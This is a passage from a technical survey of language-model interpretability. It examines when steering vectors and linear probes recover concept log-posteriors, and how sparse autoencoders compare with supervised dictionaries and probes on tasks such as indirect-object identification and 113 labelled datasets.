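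The condition that only one concept differs is hard to meet. In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues built 23 additional concepts with 50 word pairs each, and their example pair for real versus fictional is "doctor" and "wizard". These words also differ in that one relates to medicine and the other to magic. Averaging over many pairs removes such differences if they vary from pair to pair, but a difference that accompanies the concept in most pairs stays in the average.

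Even a well-made pair can fail the condition, because the condition concerns posteriors and not just words. According to the 2025 proof, as a text comes to determine its concepts, the probabilities of the other concepts become equal in x₀ and x₁, and so do their logarithms. The claim about logarithms doesn't follow. Suppose the probability that the text tells a story is 0.001 with "drives" and 0.01 with "drove". The probabilities differ by only 0.009, but the log-odds differ by 2.3, so the difference vector has a sizeable component along the storytelling direction.

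A different condition gives the same result without near-certainty. The joint log-posterior splits exactly into two parts:

log p(z | x) = log p(z_k | x) + log p(all other concepts | z_k, x)

If the second part is the same for both texts, it cancels when we subtract, and the joint theorem gives the pair formula with no further approximation. A_k is then A multiplied by a matrix that copies each log-posterior of concept k to every joint setting with that value. The pair may still change the probability of storytelling, but only by changing the probability of past tense. For example, suppose that for both texts, 60 per cent of past-tense continuations and 20 per cent of present-tense ones belong to stories. Raising the probability of past tense from 0.1 to 0.9 then raises the probability of storytelling from 0.24 to 0.56.

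### Adding the difference to an activation

Now take a third text x and steer it by adding α times the difference vector. The formula gives

f(x) + α[f(x₁) − f(x₀)] ≈ v{L(x) + α[L(x₁) − L(x₀)]} + other concepts + b

The tense log-odds shift by α times the pair's own shift. Suppose the pair moves the probability of past tense from 0.1 to 0.9. The log-odds go from −2.20 to 2.20, a shift of 4.39, and half of the difference vector is worth 2.20. The effect on the probability depends on where the text starts:

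| Probability before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −2.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.20 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 0.99 |

In every row, steering multiplies the odds by nine, as would a word that is nine times as frequent in past-tense text as in present-tense text. In the earlier example, "yesterday" multiplied the odds by 20, so adding about 0.68 of the difference vector would have the same effect.

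The second row confirms that log-odds are the right quantity. Steering changes the two log-posteriors from log 0.1 and log 0.9 to −1.20 each, which corresponds to probabilities of 0.3 each. These don't sum to one, but both log-posteriors differ from the correct value, log 0.5, by the same constant, which doesn't affect f(x).

So far, L(x) has described the process that generates text, namely how likely past tense is given the words. How the network responds to a steered activation is a separate matter. At the last layer, adding a vector d changes the log-odds between two tokens by exactly (g(y₁) − g(y₀))·d, whether or not the log-posterior formula holds. This linear rule can disagree with Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, one token is typical of past-tense text and the other of present-tense text, with a frequency ratio R of 2, so their odds in the generating process never exceed 2 to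 1. When the probability of past tense is 0.9, the odds are 1.9 to 1.1, or 1.73 to 1. If a model predicts both members of the pair correctly, adding half the difference vector multiplies these odds by another 1.73, giving about 3 to 1. Bayes' rule at the new probability of 0.99 gives 1.96 to 1.

No text could have produced the steered activation in this example. Steering is equivalent to changing the posterior only if the steered activation stays within the range that real texts produce, and texts that already express the concept strongly leave the least room for steering. Like the theorems, the calculation holds only for the last layer, but researchers usually steer earlier layers.

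### What a classifier recovers

With unlimited data, the cross-entropy loss of a logistic regression is smallest when its score w·f(x) + c equals the true log-odds of the label given the activation, if any choice of w and c can achieve that. Writing v_i and L_i for the direction and log-odds of each two-valued concept, the score is

w·f(x) + c ≈ (w·v_k)L_k(x) + Σ_{i≠k} (w·v_i)L_i(x) + w·b + c

The probe's output equals L_k(x), the log-odds of concept k, when w·v_k = 1, w·v_i = 0 for every other concept i that varies, and c = −w·b.

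Liu and colleagues state the condition for the target concept as W A_k ≈ I, where W is a weight matrix with one row per value. They leave out the conditions for the other concepts because those concepts have the same values in both members of a pair. But a probe learns from many pairs, and the other concepts vary between pairs. For example, the verb's meaning differs between "accept, accepted" and "add, added".

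Suppose the vectors v for tense and v for storytelling have length one and are 60 degrees apart. If we use the tense direction as the probe, the score is the tense log-odds plus half the storytelling log-odds. A text with tense log-odds of 0 and storytelling log-odds of 4 then scores 2, which corresponds to an 88 per cent probability of past tense instead of the correct 50 per cent. The correct probe weights are 4/3 of the tense direction minus 2/3 of the storytelling direction, which gives a vector at 30 degrees to the tense direction. The best direction for measuring a concept is therefore generally different from the direction along which the concept moves the activation.

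Correct weights exist only if v_k is not a linear combination of the other concepts' directions. This is easy to satisfy with 27 concepts and thousands of dimensions. But many researchers use sparse autoencoders because they accept the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If the other concepts' directions span the whole space, the only w that cancels them all is zero, so any probe that detects tense will also respond to something else. This limits how exact the probe can be as a reference for the autoencoder.

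The published statements also need some correction. W A_k cannot equal the identity matrix for a two-valued concept, because A_k has two opposite columns, so the product has rank one. It can equal the identity minus ½ in every entry, which is enough because subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax. The 2025 corollary gives the logit as the probability p(z_k | x), but the derivation supports the 2026 version, in which the logits are the log-posteriors up to a constant. The difference is considerable near certainty, where the log-odds keep rising while the probability barely changes. The training set adds another constant, because its pairs contain both values equally often. If 60 per cent of ordinary text is in the past tense, the probe's log-odds for the past tense are too low by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4.

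Liu and colleagues used probes to check whether representations nearly determine the concepts, as their theorem requires. They trained a probe for each of the 27 concepts on 70 per cent of the word pairs, repeated this for three random splits, and computed the entropy of the predictions. The entropy was typically between 0.1 and 0.3 bits in the smallest of three Pythia models (a family of open models for research), and mostly below 0.15 bits in the two larger ones. An entropy of 0.15 bits corresponds to a probability of about 0.98. But a confident probe is evidence that a concept is nearly certain only if the probe's logits are correct, which the corollary is supposed to establish. The problem is worse when a plane separates the word pairs perfectly, because the pairs then determine the sign of the logits much better than their size.

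### The test on 27 concepts

Liu and colleagues tested the classifier corollary on trained models from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Pythia and DeepSeek-R1 families. They represented each of 27 concepts with pairs of single words, from 4 pairs for "he, his" to 228 for German and Spanish translations. Ten are changes to a verb, such as "accept, accepts" or "begin, beginner". For each concept, they computed the difference between the two sets of representations and trained a logistic regression to tell the sets apart, which gave a weight vector. They scaled all the vectors to length one and took the dot product of every difference vector with every weight vector. They report that the resulting 27-by-27 table is close to the identity matrix, with values near 1 on the diagonal and smaller ones elsewhere.

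Much of the diagonal follows from the procedure. If a classifier places x₁ on the positive side of its plane and x₀ on the negative side, then w·[f(x₁) − f(x₀)] is positive by subtraction. The link between w and this difference is even closer when the regression penalises large weights, as the paper's scikit-learn implementation does by default. With a strong enough penalty and equal numbers of both labels, the weight vector points along the difference between the two labels' averages whatever the network has learned, so the diagonal is 1 by construction.

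The theory also doesn't quite predict a diagonal of 1, since the correct weights in the example with the 60-degree angle have a cosine of 0.87 with the difference vector. Its distinctive prediction is that the entries off the diagonal should be zero, because each classifier cancels the other concepts. Liu and colleagues require only that these entries be less than 1. Most would be small in any case, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions (the size of a Llama-2-7B representation) typically have a cosine of about 0.016.

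Some of the off-diagonal entries should not be zero. Six of the concepts link the same four verb forms, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". If all six used the same verbs, the difference from "adding" to "added" would equal the difference from "add" to "added" minus the difference from "add" to "adding". Weights that give 1 for "add" to "added" and 0 for "add" to "adding" must then give 1 for "adding" to "added", where the identity matrix has a 0. The same holds for the three concepts that connect French, German and Spanish. Because these concepts cannot vary one at a time, a perfect identity matrix would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

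Using the same word pairs twice could inflate the diagonal, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test over several random splits, with half of each concept's pairs for the difference vector and the other half for the classifier. They compared the result with classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The alignment persisted on held-out words, and they take the contrast with shuffled labels to rule out chance. The alignment also persisted for eight new and noisier concepts, such as "good, bad" and "authentic, fake".

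The split test is good evidence that a concept moves different words in a similar direction. This supports the linear representation hypothesis, but scaling every vector to length one discards the distances that could distinguish the log-posterior formula from the gradient-descent account. A more specific test would keep the lengths and add words such as "yesterday" to an ambiguous sentence. If the formula is right, each word should move the representation in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency ratio.

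### Measuring and steering at the output layer

The word pairs come from *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which uses a different theory. It defines a concept by the outputs it changes, such as "king" and "queen". Its theorems are about the network's softmax and don't require the network's probabilities to match those of any generating process.

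The measurement theorem assumes that g(queen) − g(king), g(woman) − g(man) and all similar differences between output vectors are positive multiples of one vector u. The softmax formula then implies that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are a positive multiple of f(x)·u. A linear probe along u therefore measures the concept in the sense that it predicts which word in a pair the network will assign the higher probability.

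By the intervention theorem, if a vector d in the space of f(x) has d·u > 0 for the target concept and d·u′ = 0 for every concept that can vary independently of it, then adding d to f(x) raises the target's log-odds and leaves the others unchanged. This follows from (f(x) + αd)·u = f(x)·u + α d·u. Measuring and steering therefore use different vectors, as with w and v above.

To connect the two, the paper introduces a causal inner product, defined by a matrix M chosen so that uᵀMu′ = 0 whenever u and u′ measure concepts that can vary independently. The vector Mu is then a suitable steering direction for the concept that u measures. Park, Choe and Veitch propose the inverse covariance matrix of the vocabulary's output vectors as M. The ordinary inner product lacks this justification, because stretching the space of f(x) and shrinking that of g(y) to match leaves every prediction unchanged.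 Cosines between difference vectors and the entries of Liu and colleagues' normalised table therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of how to stretch the spaces.

### Interventions on the generating process

Causal representation learning, the study of how to recover hidden causes from data, offers another way for a classifier to recover a posterior. Suppose we have ordinary data with distribution p⁰ and equally many examples generated after an intervention, with distribution p¹. By Bayes' rule, the best classifier for telling them apart has the logit

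log p¹(x) − log p⁰(x)

If the hidden variables are recoverable from x, this log-density ratio simplifies. The joint density of the hidden variables is a product of factors, one for each variable given its causes, and an intervention on z_k replaces only the factor for z_k. The other factors cancel in the ratio, so the logit depends only on z_k and its causes. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) builds on such ratios for Gaussian hidden variables with linear causal links. It proves that interventions on single variables can identify the hidden variables even if nobody knows which variable each intervention changed.

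For text, the ratio has a direct link to the log-posterior. Suppose we force tense to be past in a grammar where nothing else influences tense. The forced texts then have the distribution p(x | past), and

log p(x | past) − log p(x) = log p(past | x) − log p(past)

The classifier's logit is the log-posterior minus a constant. This result concerns only the generating process and would hold for a classifier that was never given a language model's activations. It therefore defines the quantity a probe is meant to recover, independently of any claim about f(x).

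We can select past-tense sentences from ordinary text, but we can't rerun the process that produced the text with the tense forced. Selecting and forcing give different data if other factors, such as genre, influence tense. Suppose half of all texts are stories, and that 80 per cent of stories and 40 per cent of other texts are in the past tense. Forcing every text into the past tense leaves the share of stories at 50 per cent. Selecting past-tense texts raises it to 67 per cent, so a classifier trained to distinguish the selected texts from the rest also learns to recognise stories.

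*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory for selected data of this kind. It replaces interventions with datasets conditioned on noisy concept values, and defines a concept as a linear function of continuous hidden variables. It proves that the concepts are identifiable up to simple linear transformations if there are enough sufficiently varied datasets. The theory suits the data researchers have, but, as Liu and colleagues object, it treats text as continuous and assumes the hidden variables can be recovered from it.

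*Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes sparse shift autoencoders, which do not require pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. The autoencoder reconstructs the difference between two texts' activations, f(x₁) − f(x₀), instead of the activations themselves, and the texts may differ in several unknown concepts. Sparsity here means that few concepts change within a pair, which is easier to arrange than a text with few active concepts. The individual concept directions are identifiable up to order and scale under certain assumptions. These include that the network represents concepts linearly and that the process generating the pairs changes concepts in varied enough combinations.

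### Steering as a change of prior

The pair corollary predicts that steering shifts log-odds in proportion to its strength. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a closely related prediction on a model's behaviour. They compared steering with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In their account, the examples supply evidence for a concept, and steering changes its prior:

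log-odds of the concept = log prior odds + steering shift + evidence from the examples

The steering shift is proportional to the strength of the added vector and is the same for every input. The evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples N, in proportion to N^(1−a), where a is a constant fitted to the data.

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement was something the model would say. The prompts contained up to 128 example answers in character. To compute the steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the last-token activations over one dataset and subtracted the average over a contrasting one. They then fitted the equation to the model's probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" and used it to predict these probabilities at steering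 strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 across the five personas.

The equation also accounts for sudden changes in behaviour. If the log-odds are −3, a steering shift of 2 raises the probability of a persona-matching answer from 0.05 to 0.27. If earlier examples have already brought the log-odds to −1, the same shift raises it from 0.27 to 0.73. A small change in either the prompt or the steering strength can therefore switch the model from mostly giving answers that don't match the persona to mostly giving ones that do.

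The design largely rules out the possibility that the vector simply makes "Yes" more likely without involving any concept, because "Yes" matches the persona for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. The two interventions also add up in log-odds, which is stronger evidence than a smooth response to steering alone. But the fit treats the probability of a matching answer as the model's belief in the persona. It describes how the network's behaviour responds, and does not compare that belief with a posterior from any generating process. A single answer also cannot distinguish a changed prior from added evidence, since multiplying either the prior odds or the likelihood ratio by nine gives the same posterior. Distinguishing them depends on the claim that the steering shift stays the same as the prompt changes.

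The steering vector in these experiments is a difference between averages of selected data, so by the argument about stories and past tense, it should also contain directions for concepts that accompany the target. *Stories in Space* (2026), which uses linear probes to track a model's beliefs about a story, contains a possible example. It reports that the effect of steering varies systematically with its strength, and that steering for sadness also changes the model's belief that the story is angry. This could be a fault in the vector, which may contain some of the anger direction, or the model may correctly infer that sad stories are more often angry. To distinguish these explanations, one could compute the vector from texts in which sadness and anger vary independently and check whether the effect on anger remains.

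## How do unsupervised features compare with supervised ones?

A supervised dictionary is a closer counterpart to a sparse autoencoder than a probe is. Both reconstruct the whole activation as a sum of vectors, but the supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute that a researcher has chosen and labelled. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built such a dictionary for a task whose mechanism was already fairly well understood, and checked it before comparing any autoencoder with it.

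### A task with a known mechanism

In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Three attributes describe each prompt. IO is the indirect object (Mary), S is the subject, whose name occurs twice (John), and Pos records whether the indirect object comes first or second in the opening clause. Makelov and colleagues generated prompts from 216 names and three sentence templates, one of which they kept for testing. The model produced the right name on about 91 per cent of test prompts and gave it a higher probability than the subject's name on about 99 per cent.

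The choice of attributes came from earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who had traced the task to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Some of these heads detect the repeated name. Others pass its identity and position to heads called name movers, which then avoid the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. Wang and colleagues found this by intervening on the heads, without using sparse autoencoders, so their work is independent evidence that the network uses something like these three attributes. The labels are exact because the prompts come from templates.

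### One vector for each attribute value

For a given head, let f(x) be its output, or one of the query, key and value vectors it computes on the way. With f̄ for the average over all prompts, the dictionary approximates each activation as

f(x) ≈ f̄ + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors by averaging. For example, u(IO = Mary) is the average activation over all prompts in which Mary is the indirect object, minus f̄.

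Suppose, with invented numbers, that activations have two coordinates and depend only on IO and Pos:

| Indirect object | Position | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | first | (5, 3) |
| Mary | second | (5, 1) |
| Anna | first | (1, 3) |
| Anna | second | (1, 1) |

If all four cases are equally common, the overall average is (3, 2) and the average for Mary is (5, 2), so Mary's vector is (2, 0). In the same way, Anna's vector is (−2, 0) and the vector for first position is (0, 1). Adding (3, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1) gives (5, 3), the correct activation for Mary in first position. To change the name to Anna, we subtract (2, 0) and add (−2, 0), which gives (1, 3).

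Averaging fails when the attributes are correlated. If Mary comes first in three quarters of her prompts and Anna in one quarter of hers, Mary's vector becomes (2, 0.5) and the vector for first position becomes (1, 1). Each now contains part of the other, and their sum with the overall average is (6, 3.5) instead of (5, 3). This is the problem that selected data caused for tense and storytelling. The remedy is to fit all the vectors together by least squares, minimising

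Σ_x ‖f(x) − f̄ − u(IO) − u(S) − u(Pos)‖²

In the example, this recovers (2, 0) and (0, 1) despite the correlation. Makelov and colleagues recommend least squares in general, but they could use averages for their main results because the three attributes vary independently in their prompts.

With unlimited data, the vectors that a dictionary of averages assigns to an attribute are all zero exactly when the best linear probe for that attribute can do no better than one that ignores the activation. The dictionary therefore has nonzero vectors only for attributes that the activation linearly encodes.

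### Validating the dictionary

Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 prompts and tested them on other prompts. They first replaced activations with their reconstructions, to see whether three vectors were enough for the model to do the task. They then replaced each activation with the average activation plus whatever the reconstruction had missed. If the missing part contains nothing relevant, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. The dictionary did well on both tests.

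The next test edited one attribute at a time, as in f(x) − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = Mike), and compared the result with the activation the model computes for the same prompt with Mike in place of Mary. Such counterfactual pairs are easy to make from templates, unlike the pairs from natural text discussed earlier. Where the test was informative, the edited activation led to the same next token as the real one in more than 80 per cent of cases. The test was uninformative for many edits to S, because the unedited activation already gave the same token.

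A dictionary built from labels agrees with those labels by construction, so its interpretability needed a stricter test. A head computes how much to attend to a position by taking the dot product of a query and a key. If both are sums of dictionary vectors, that product splits into a sum of products between pairs of vectors. In one name mover (head 0 of layer 10), most of these pairwise products were close to zero. The large ones matched S with S and Pos with Pos, as the account by Wang and colleagues predicts. The head also had a negative interaction between IO and IO, which was not built into the dictionary and suggests that the head partly suppresses the correct name as well.

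Supervised features need validation because even perfectly accurate labels can be the wrong reference. For example, the first, second and third names in a prompt carry the same information as IO, S and Pos. Yet a dictionary with a vector for each of those names approximated the model's behaviour poorly, probably because Pos depends on whether the second and third names match, and a sum with one vector per name cannot express a match.

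### The first scores

Makelov and colleagues trained one set of autoencoders on the task's own prompts and another on ordinary web text. Requiring an autoencoder to have exactly one feature for "IO = Mary" would be unfair, since other dictionaries could be equally useful. The researchers therefore used a search procedure to choose which features to edit. Given an activation f(x₀) and its counterfactual f(x₁), the procedure could remove features active in the first and add features active in the second, up to k in total, to bring the edited activation as close as possible to f(x₁).

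This freedom means that a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of IO, S and Pos could make any edit by swapping one feature, even though it doesn't separate the three attributes. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. They first subtract the constant term from the reconstruction. A feature's weight is then the dot product of its contribution with the remaining vector, divided by that vector's squared length, so the weights add up to 1. In the numerical example, Mary in first position is (2, 1) after subtracting the average. Mary's vector has a weight of 4/5 and the position vector has a weight of 1/5. Removing four fifths of the activation is right for changing the name but far too much for changing the position.

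The task-trained autoencoders reconstructed the activations noticeably worse than the supervised dictionary. Changing up to six of their features could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO. The autoencoders trained on web text did worse still. Edits with them often required changing 32 or more features to have any noticeable effect, and sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the task prompts with fixed, random decoder directions. These worked about as well for editing as the ones trained on web text.

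Many features in both kinds of autoencoder nevertheless looked meaningful, because they were active on a describable set of prompts, such as those with a certain indirect object. The types of feature also fitted the known role of each head. Checking only whether features matched a description would have made the web-text autoencoders look much better than the editing test did.

### Occlusion and over-splitting

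Two failures stood out. The first, feature occlusion, occurred in the queries of the same name mover, which contain both the indirect object (IO) and the subject (S). Both matter for the output, and removing either changes the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. The autoencoders found a feature for almost every indirect object but never for more than 22 of the subjects. This held even when Makelov and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 8,192 features, varied the sparsity penalty by a factor of a hundred, and trained for much longer.

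The supervised vectors for the indirect object (IO) were slightly longer than those for the subject (S), which may explain why the autoencoder found so few subject features. To test this, researchers subtracted a growing fraction of the IO vector from every activation and retrained the autoencoder each time. More subject features appeared as they removed more of the IO vector. This is a good use of a supervised dictionary, because the test required shortening one attribute's vector without changing the other's. A constructed example with random vectors of the same lengths as the supervised ones reproduced the effect, but only under a strict criterion for counting a feature as found.

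The second failure, over-splitting, affected Pos. This attribute has two values, but the autoencoders used ten or more features for it, each active on a small group of prompts with no evident common meaning. The groups were more similar across training runs and datasets than expected by chance, so overfitting alone does not explain them.

Makelov and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simple artificial case. Each activation is μ or −μ, with equal probability, plus random noise in 100 dimensions, where μ has length 2. The ideal dictionary has two features, one for each sign. But an autoencoder with 1,000 features taken from random samples had a lower total loss than the ideal one at every sparsity penalty they tried, even in the limit of unlimited data. This is probably because the noise has an average squared length of 100, while that of μ is only 4, so reconstructing the noise can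 reduce the loss far more than representing the concept. Better training would not help, as with the overly tight sparsity limits that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied.

### Better autoencoders

Later autoencoders scored better on editing. A month after the first results, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) called the original selection of autoencoders unfair. Makelov had trained new ones with improved methods, including gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. For each head, he kept the version whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. The gated autoencoders almost matched the supervised dictionary when only two features were exchanged. TopK autoencoders limited to three active features did better than the gated ones in most cases. The revised paper (Makelov, Lange and Nanda,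 2025), which kept its original title, accordingly describes gated and TopK autoencoders as competitive with supervised features, and the original type as markedly worse.

The improvement shows that unsupervised training can find usable features for this task, but it is weaker evidence that someone without labels could find and use them. The gated autoencoders were selected using counterfactual pairs, and the limit of three active features came from knowing that the task has three attributes. The search could also use the target activation to choose different features for every prompt. Edits became less accurate when the search was restricted to features already identified with an attribute value. All the successful autoencoders were trained only on the task's prompts, whereas the ones researchers usually study are trained on general text.

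The follow-up also measured the cosine similarity between the features and the supervised vectors. It was substantial for IO and low for Pos, as one would expect if Pos was split. The gated autoencoders were better at editing, but their features were somewhat less similar to the supervised vectors than those of the original type, so ranking the two types by similarity would have put the less useful one first.

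### Other tasks and larger models

The method depends on knowing which heads to examine, and few tasks have been studied as closely as this one. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for relevant components. They take pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute and estimate how the model's output would change if one component received another's activation from the second prompt. The estimate multiplies the difference between that activation on the two prompts by the gradient of the output measure (averaged over both prompts), so a few runs of the model cover every connection. The connections with the largest estimated effects show where to compute the supervised vectors.

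A second shortcut avoids training an autoencoder for each head. Every head adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and public autoencoders exist for that stream. Venhoff and colleagues take the features active in the stream, keep those that point in a similar direction to the head's output, and fit their coefficients by least squares.

On the indirect-object task, the automatically located dictionary scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction tests, where 1 is perfect, and more than 90 per cent of its edits succeeded. The two public autoencoders for GPT-2 Small mostly failed to edit the subject or the order of the names, even with 16 features. Venhoff and colleagues then tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on a task in which the model has to continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt. The supervised dictionaries again did well, with scores above 0.9 and at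 least 80 per cent of edits successful. In the most favourable case for the Gemma model, 40 to 50 per cent of the autoencoders' edits succeeded when they used 16 features. When they used two, 25 per cent succeeded for the autoencoder with about 65,000 features in total and around 5 per cent for the one with 16,000.

These results extend the finding that autoencoders trained on general text work poorly for editing. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the supervised vectors come from the head's own output, while the autoencoder was trained on the sum of many components. Part of the gap may be due to the conversion. The fitted coefficients can also be negative, unlike those in an ordinary autoencoder. The results do not show that the method works on the largest models, since Gemma-2-2B has only about two billion parameters.

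### Probes on 113 datasets

Most labelled concepts have no known circuit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features help detect such concepts. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet expresses happiness, or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each prompt, they recorded the last token's activation in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and ran it through a public autoencoder. They then picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the two labels and trained a linear probe on them.

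Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder probes with five standard methods trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To avoid crediting the autoencoder with lucky wins, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved this practitioner's results. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without them.

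That is not surprising, because the autoencoder only transforms the activation and cannot add information. Its advantage should appear when labels are scarce. If a single feature represents the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it, whereas a probe on the raw activation has to fit thousands of weights. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one label as rare as 5 per cent, and mislabelled up to half of the training examples. The autoencoder probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight datasets whose test prompts differed systematically from the training prompts, for example in language, the autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression.

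One of those datasets labels English sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room". The eight features with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. When a language model ranked the features by relevance and the probe used only the most relevant, the AUC on the altered prompts rose by 0.024. The dictionary contained a suitable feature, but the selection procedure had also chosen unsuitable ones. These unsuitable features cannot explain the whole deficit, because across the 113 datasets probes generally improved when they used more features and when the autoencoders were less sparse. Either the concepts were spread over many features, or the extra features supplied other clues to the label.

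Some studies have found that autoencoder features have an advantage in classification. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that one such study used a probe on the last token's hidden state as its baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues' autoencoder probes also seemed to have an advantage when they combined information from all tokens, but it shrank once the baseline could use all tokens too.

### Detection and steering benchmarks

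AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well methods detect concepts and steer models with them. It compares autoencoder features with probes, simple prompting, and difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. The autoencoders steered poorly relative to simple baselines. When later work on the same benchmark used supervision to select and label the features, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes the model with labelled examples. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from choosing the wrong features or misdescribing them. But needing labels to find features removes part of an autoencoder's advantage over methods that learn from labels directly.

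The gap remains in some newer comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, which tests whether steering can make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language and stay relevant. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on the autoencoder's code. The two methods used different layers (20 and 25), so Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the result compares whole procedures and the advantage cannot be attributed to the autoencoder alone.

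### Missing, split or differently divided

An autoencoder can do worse than a supervised method because it has no feature for the concept, because it has several, or because the labels divide the data differently from how the network does. In the living-room example, there is a fourth possible cause: a good feature exists, but the researcher did not pick it. The usual scores do not distinguish between these causes. Suppose ten features each activate on a different tenth of the prompts with the indirect object first, and on nothing else. Each feature has perfect precision, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18. A researcher who looked only for the best single feature would conclude that the autoencoder had missed the concept, although the ten features together identify it perfectly.

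Allowing combinations of features, as the editing test does, can detect splitting. If performance recovers with ten features, the information was there. Absorption, a related failure in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one, needs more care. For example, a past-tense feature might not activate on "drove" because a separate feature for "drove" already includes the past tense. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that because of splitting and absorption, an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent. If a probe finds the concept in the original activation but not in the reconstruction, that is evidence that the information is missing. Even then, the autoencoder might have dropped it because it was small, as occlusion suggests, rather than because the network doesn't use it.

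The third case is the hardest, because the reference is at fault. Makelov and colleagues describe a dictionary that represents each name as a gender vector plus a smaller correction for the individual. If the gender vector has length 3 and the correction has length 1 at right angles to it, the correction for Mary has a cosine of only 0.32 with the supervised vector for Mary. Yet replacing both features with John's would change Mary to John without error. They also consider features that each represent a small group of names, with overlapping groups, so that a combination of features identifies the individual. They judged that their own autoencoders resembled this arrangement more than any other they considered. With two names per group, a feature for "Mary or Anna" has a precision of 0.5 for Mary if the names are equally common. Such a dictionary may be less convenient for people, but the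 low precision does not show that it describes the network wrongly.

The supervised dictionary has some authority as ground truth in the indirect-object task because replacing activations with three labelled vectors preserved the model's behaviour, and changing one of the vectors changed that behaviour as predicted. Nobody has run these tests for most of the 113 labels that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The model may never use the distinction between front-page headlines and others, for example, just as the encoders that Ravichander and colleagues trained did not need tense for their task. If an autoencoder does poorly on that label, that is a reason not to use it for detecting front-page headlines, but much weaker evidence that it misrepresents the network.

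### Concepts nobody has labelled

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025), Peng and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be inferior for working with known concepts. They argue that the negative results all concern tasks that specify the concept in advance, and that autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts, such as unknown biases in a model's output or unknown predictors of health outcomes. A probe cannot discover such concepts because training it requires labels for them.

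The distinction is sound, and the comparisons above do not test how well autoencoders suggest hypotheses. They do bear on whether a concept with no feature in the autoencoder is also absent from the model. Someone who used the autoencoder's features to explore the name mover's queries would have found the indirect objects and missed nearly all the subjects, even though both affect the answer. Because of over-splitting, they would also have seen ten or more apparent discoveries where the task has one two-valued attribute. Once a researcher has described a feature in words, other people can label new texts for it, train a probe on them, and then compare the feature with this supervised estimate.

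## What do tests with planted concepts show?

A researcher who plants a concept in the data knows its true value for every example, without labeling anything or using a probe as a proxy. If a feature and a probe disagree, the researcher can compare both with the planted value. However, the researcher also decides how many concepts there are, how often they occur and how they combine, so the results apply to a language model only as far as those choices resemble what the model has learned.

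The simplest method plants concepts directly in the activations. A program draws a set of directions and adds some of them together to make each activation, without any network or text. This tests whether an autoencoder can find directions that are known to be there. Planting a concept in the training text, as Mueller and colleagues did with a four-concept grammar, also tests whether a network learns to represent it. Networks trained on board games allow similar tests, because the position on the board is always known.

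### 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activations as

f = Σ_i c_i d_i + b

where the d_i are 16,384 directions of length one, b is a constant vector, and c_i is the strength of concept i, which is zero when the concept is absent. On average, 34 concepts are active at once. The most common have a probability of up to 40 per cent, and the rarest of 0.05 per cent.

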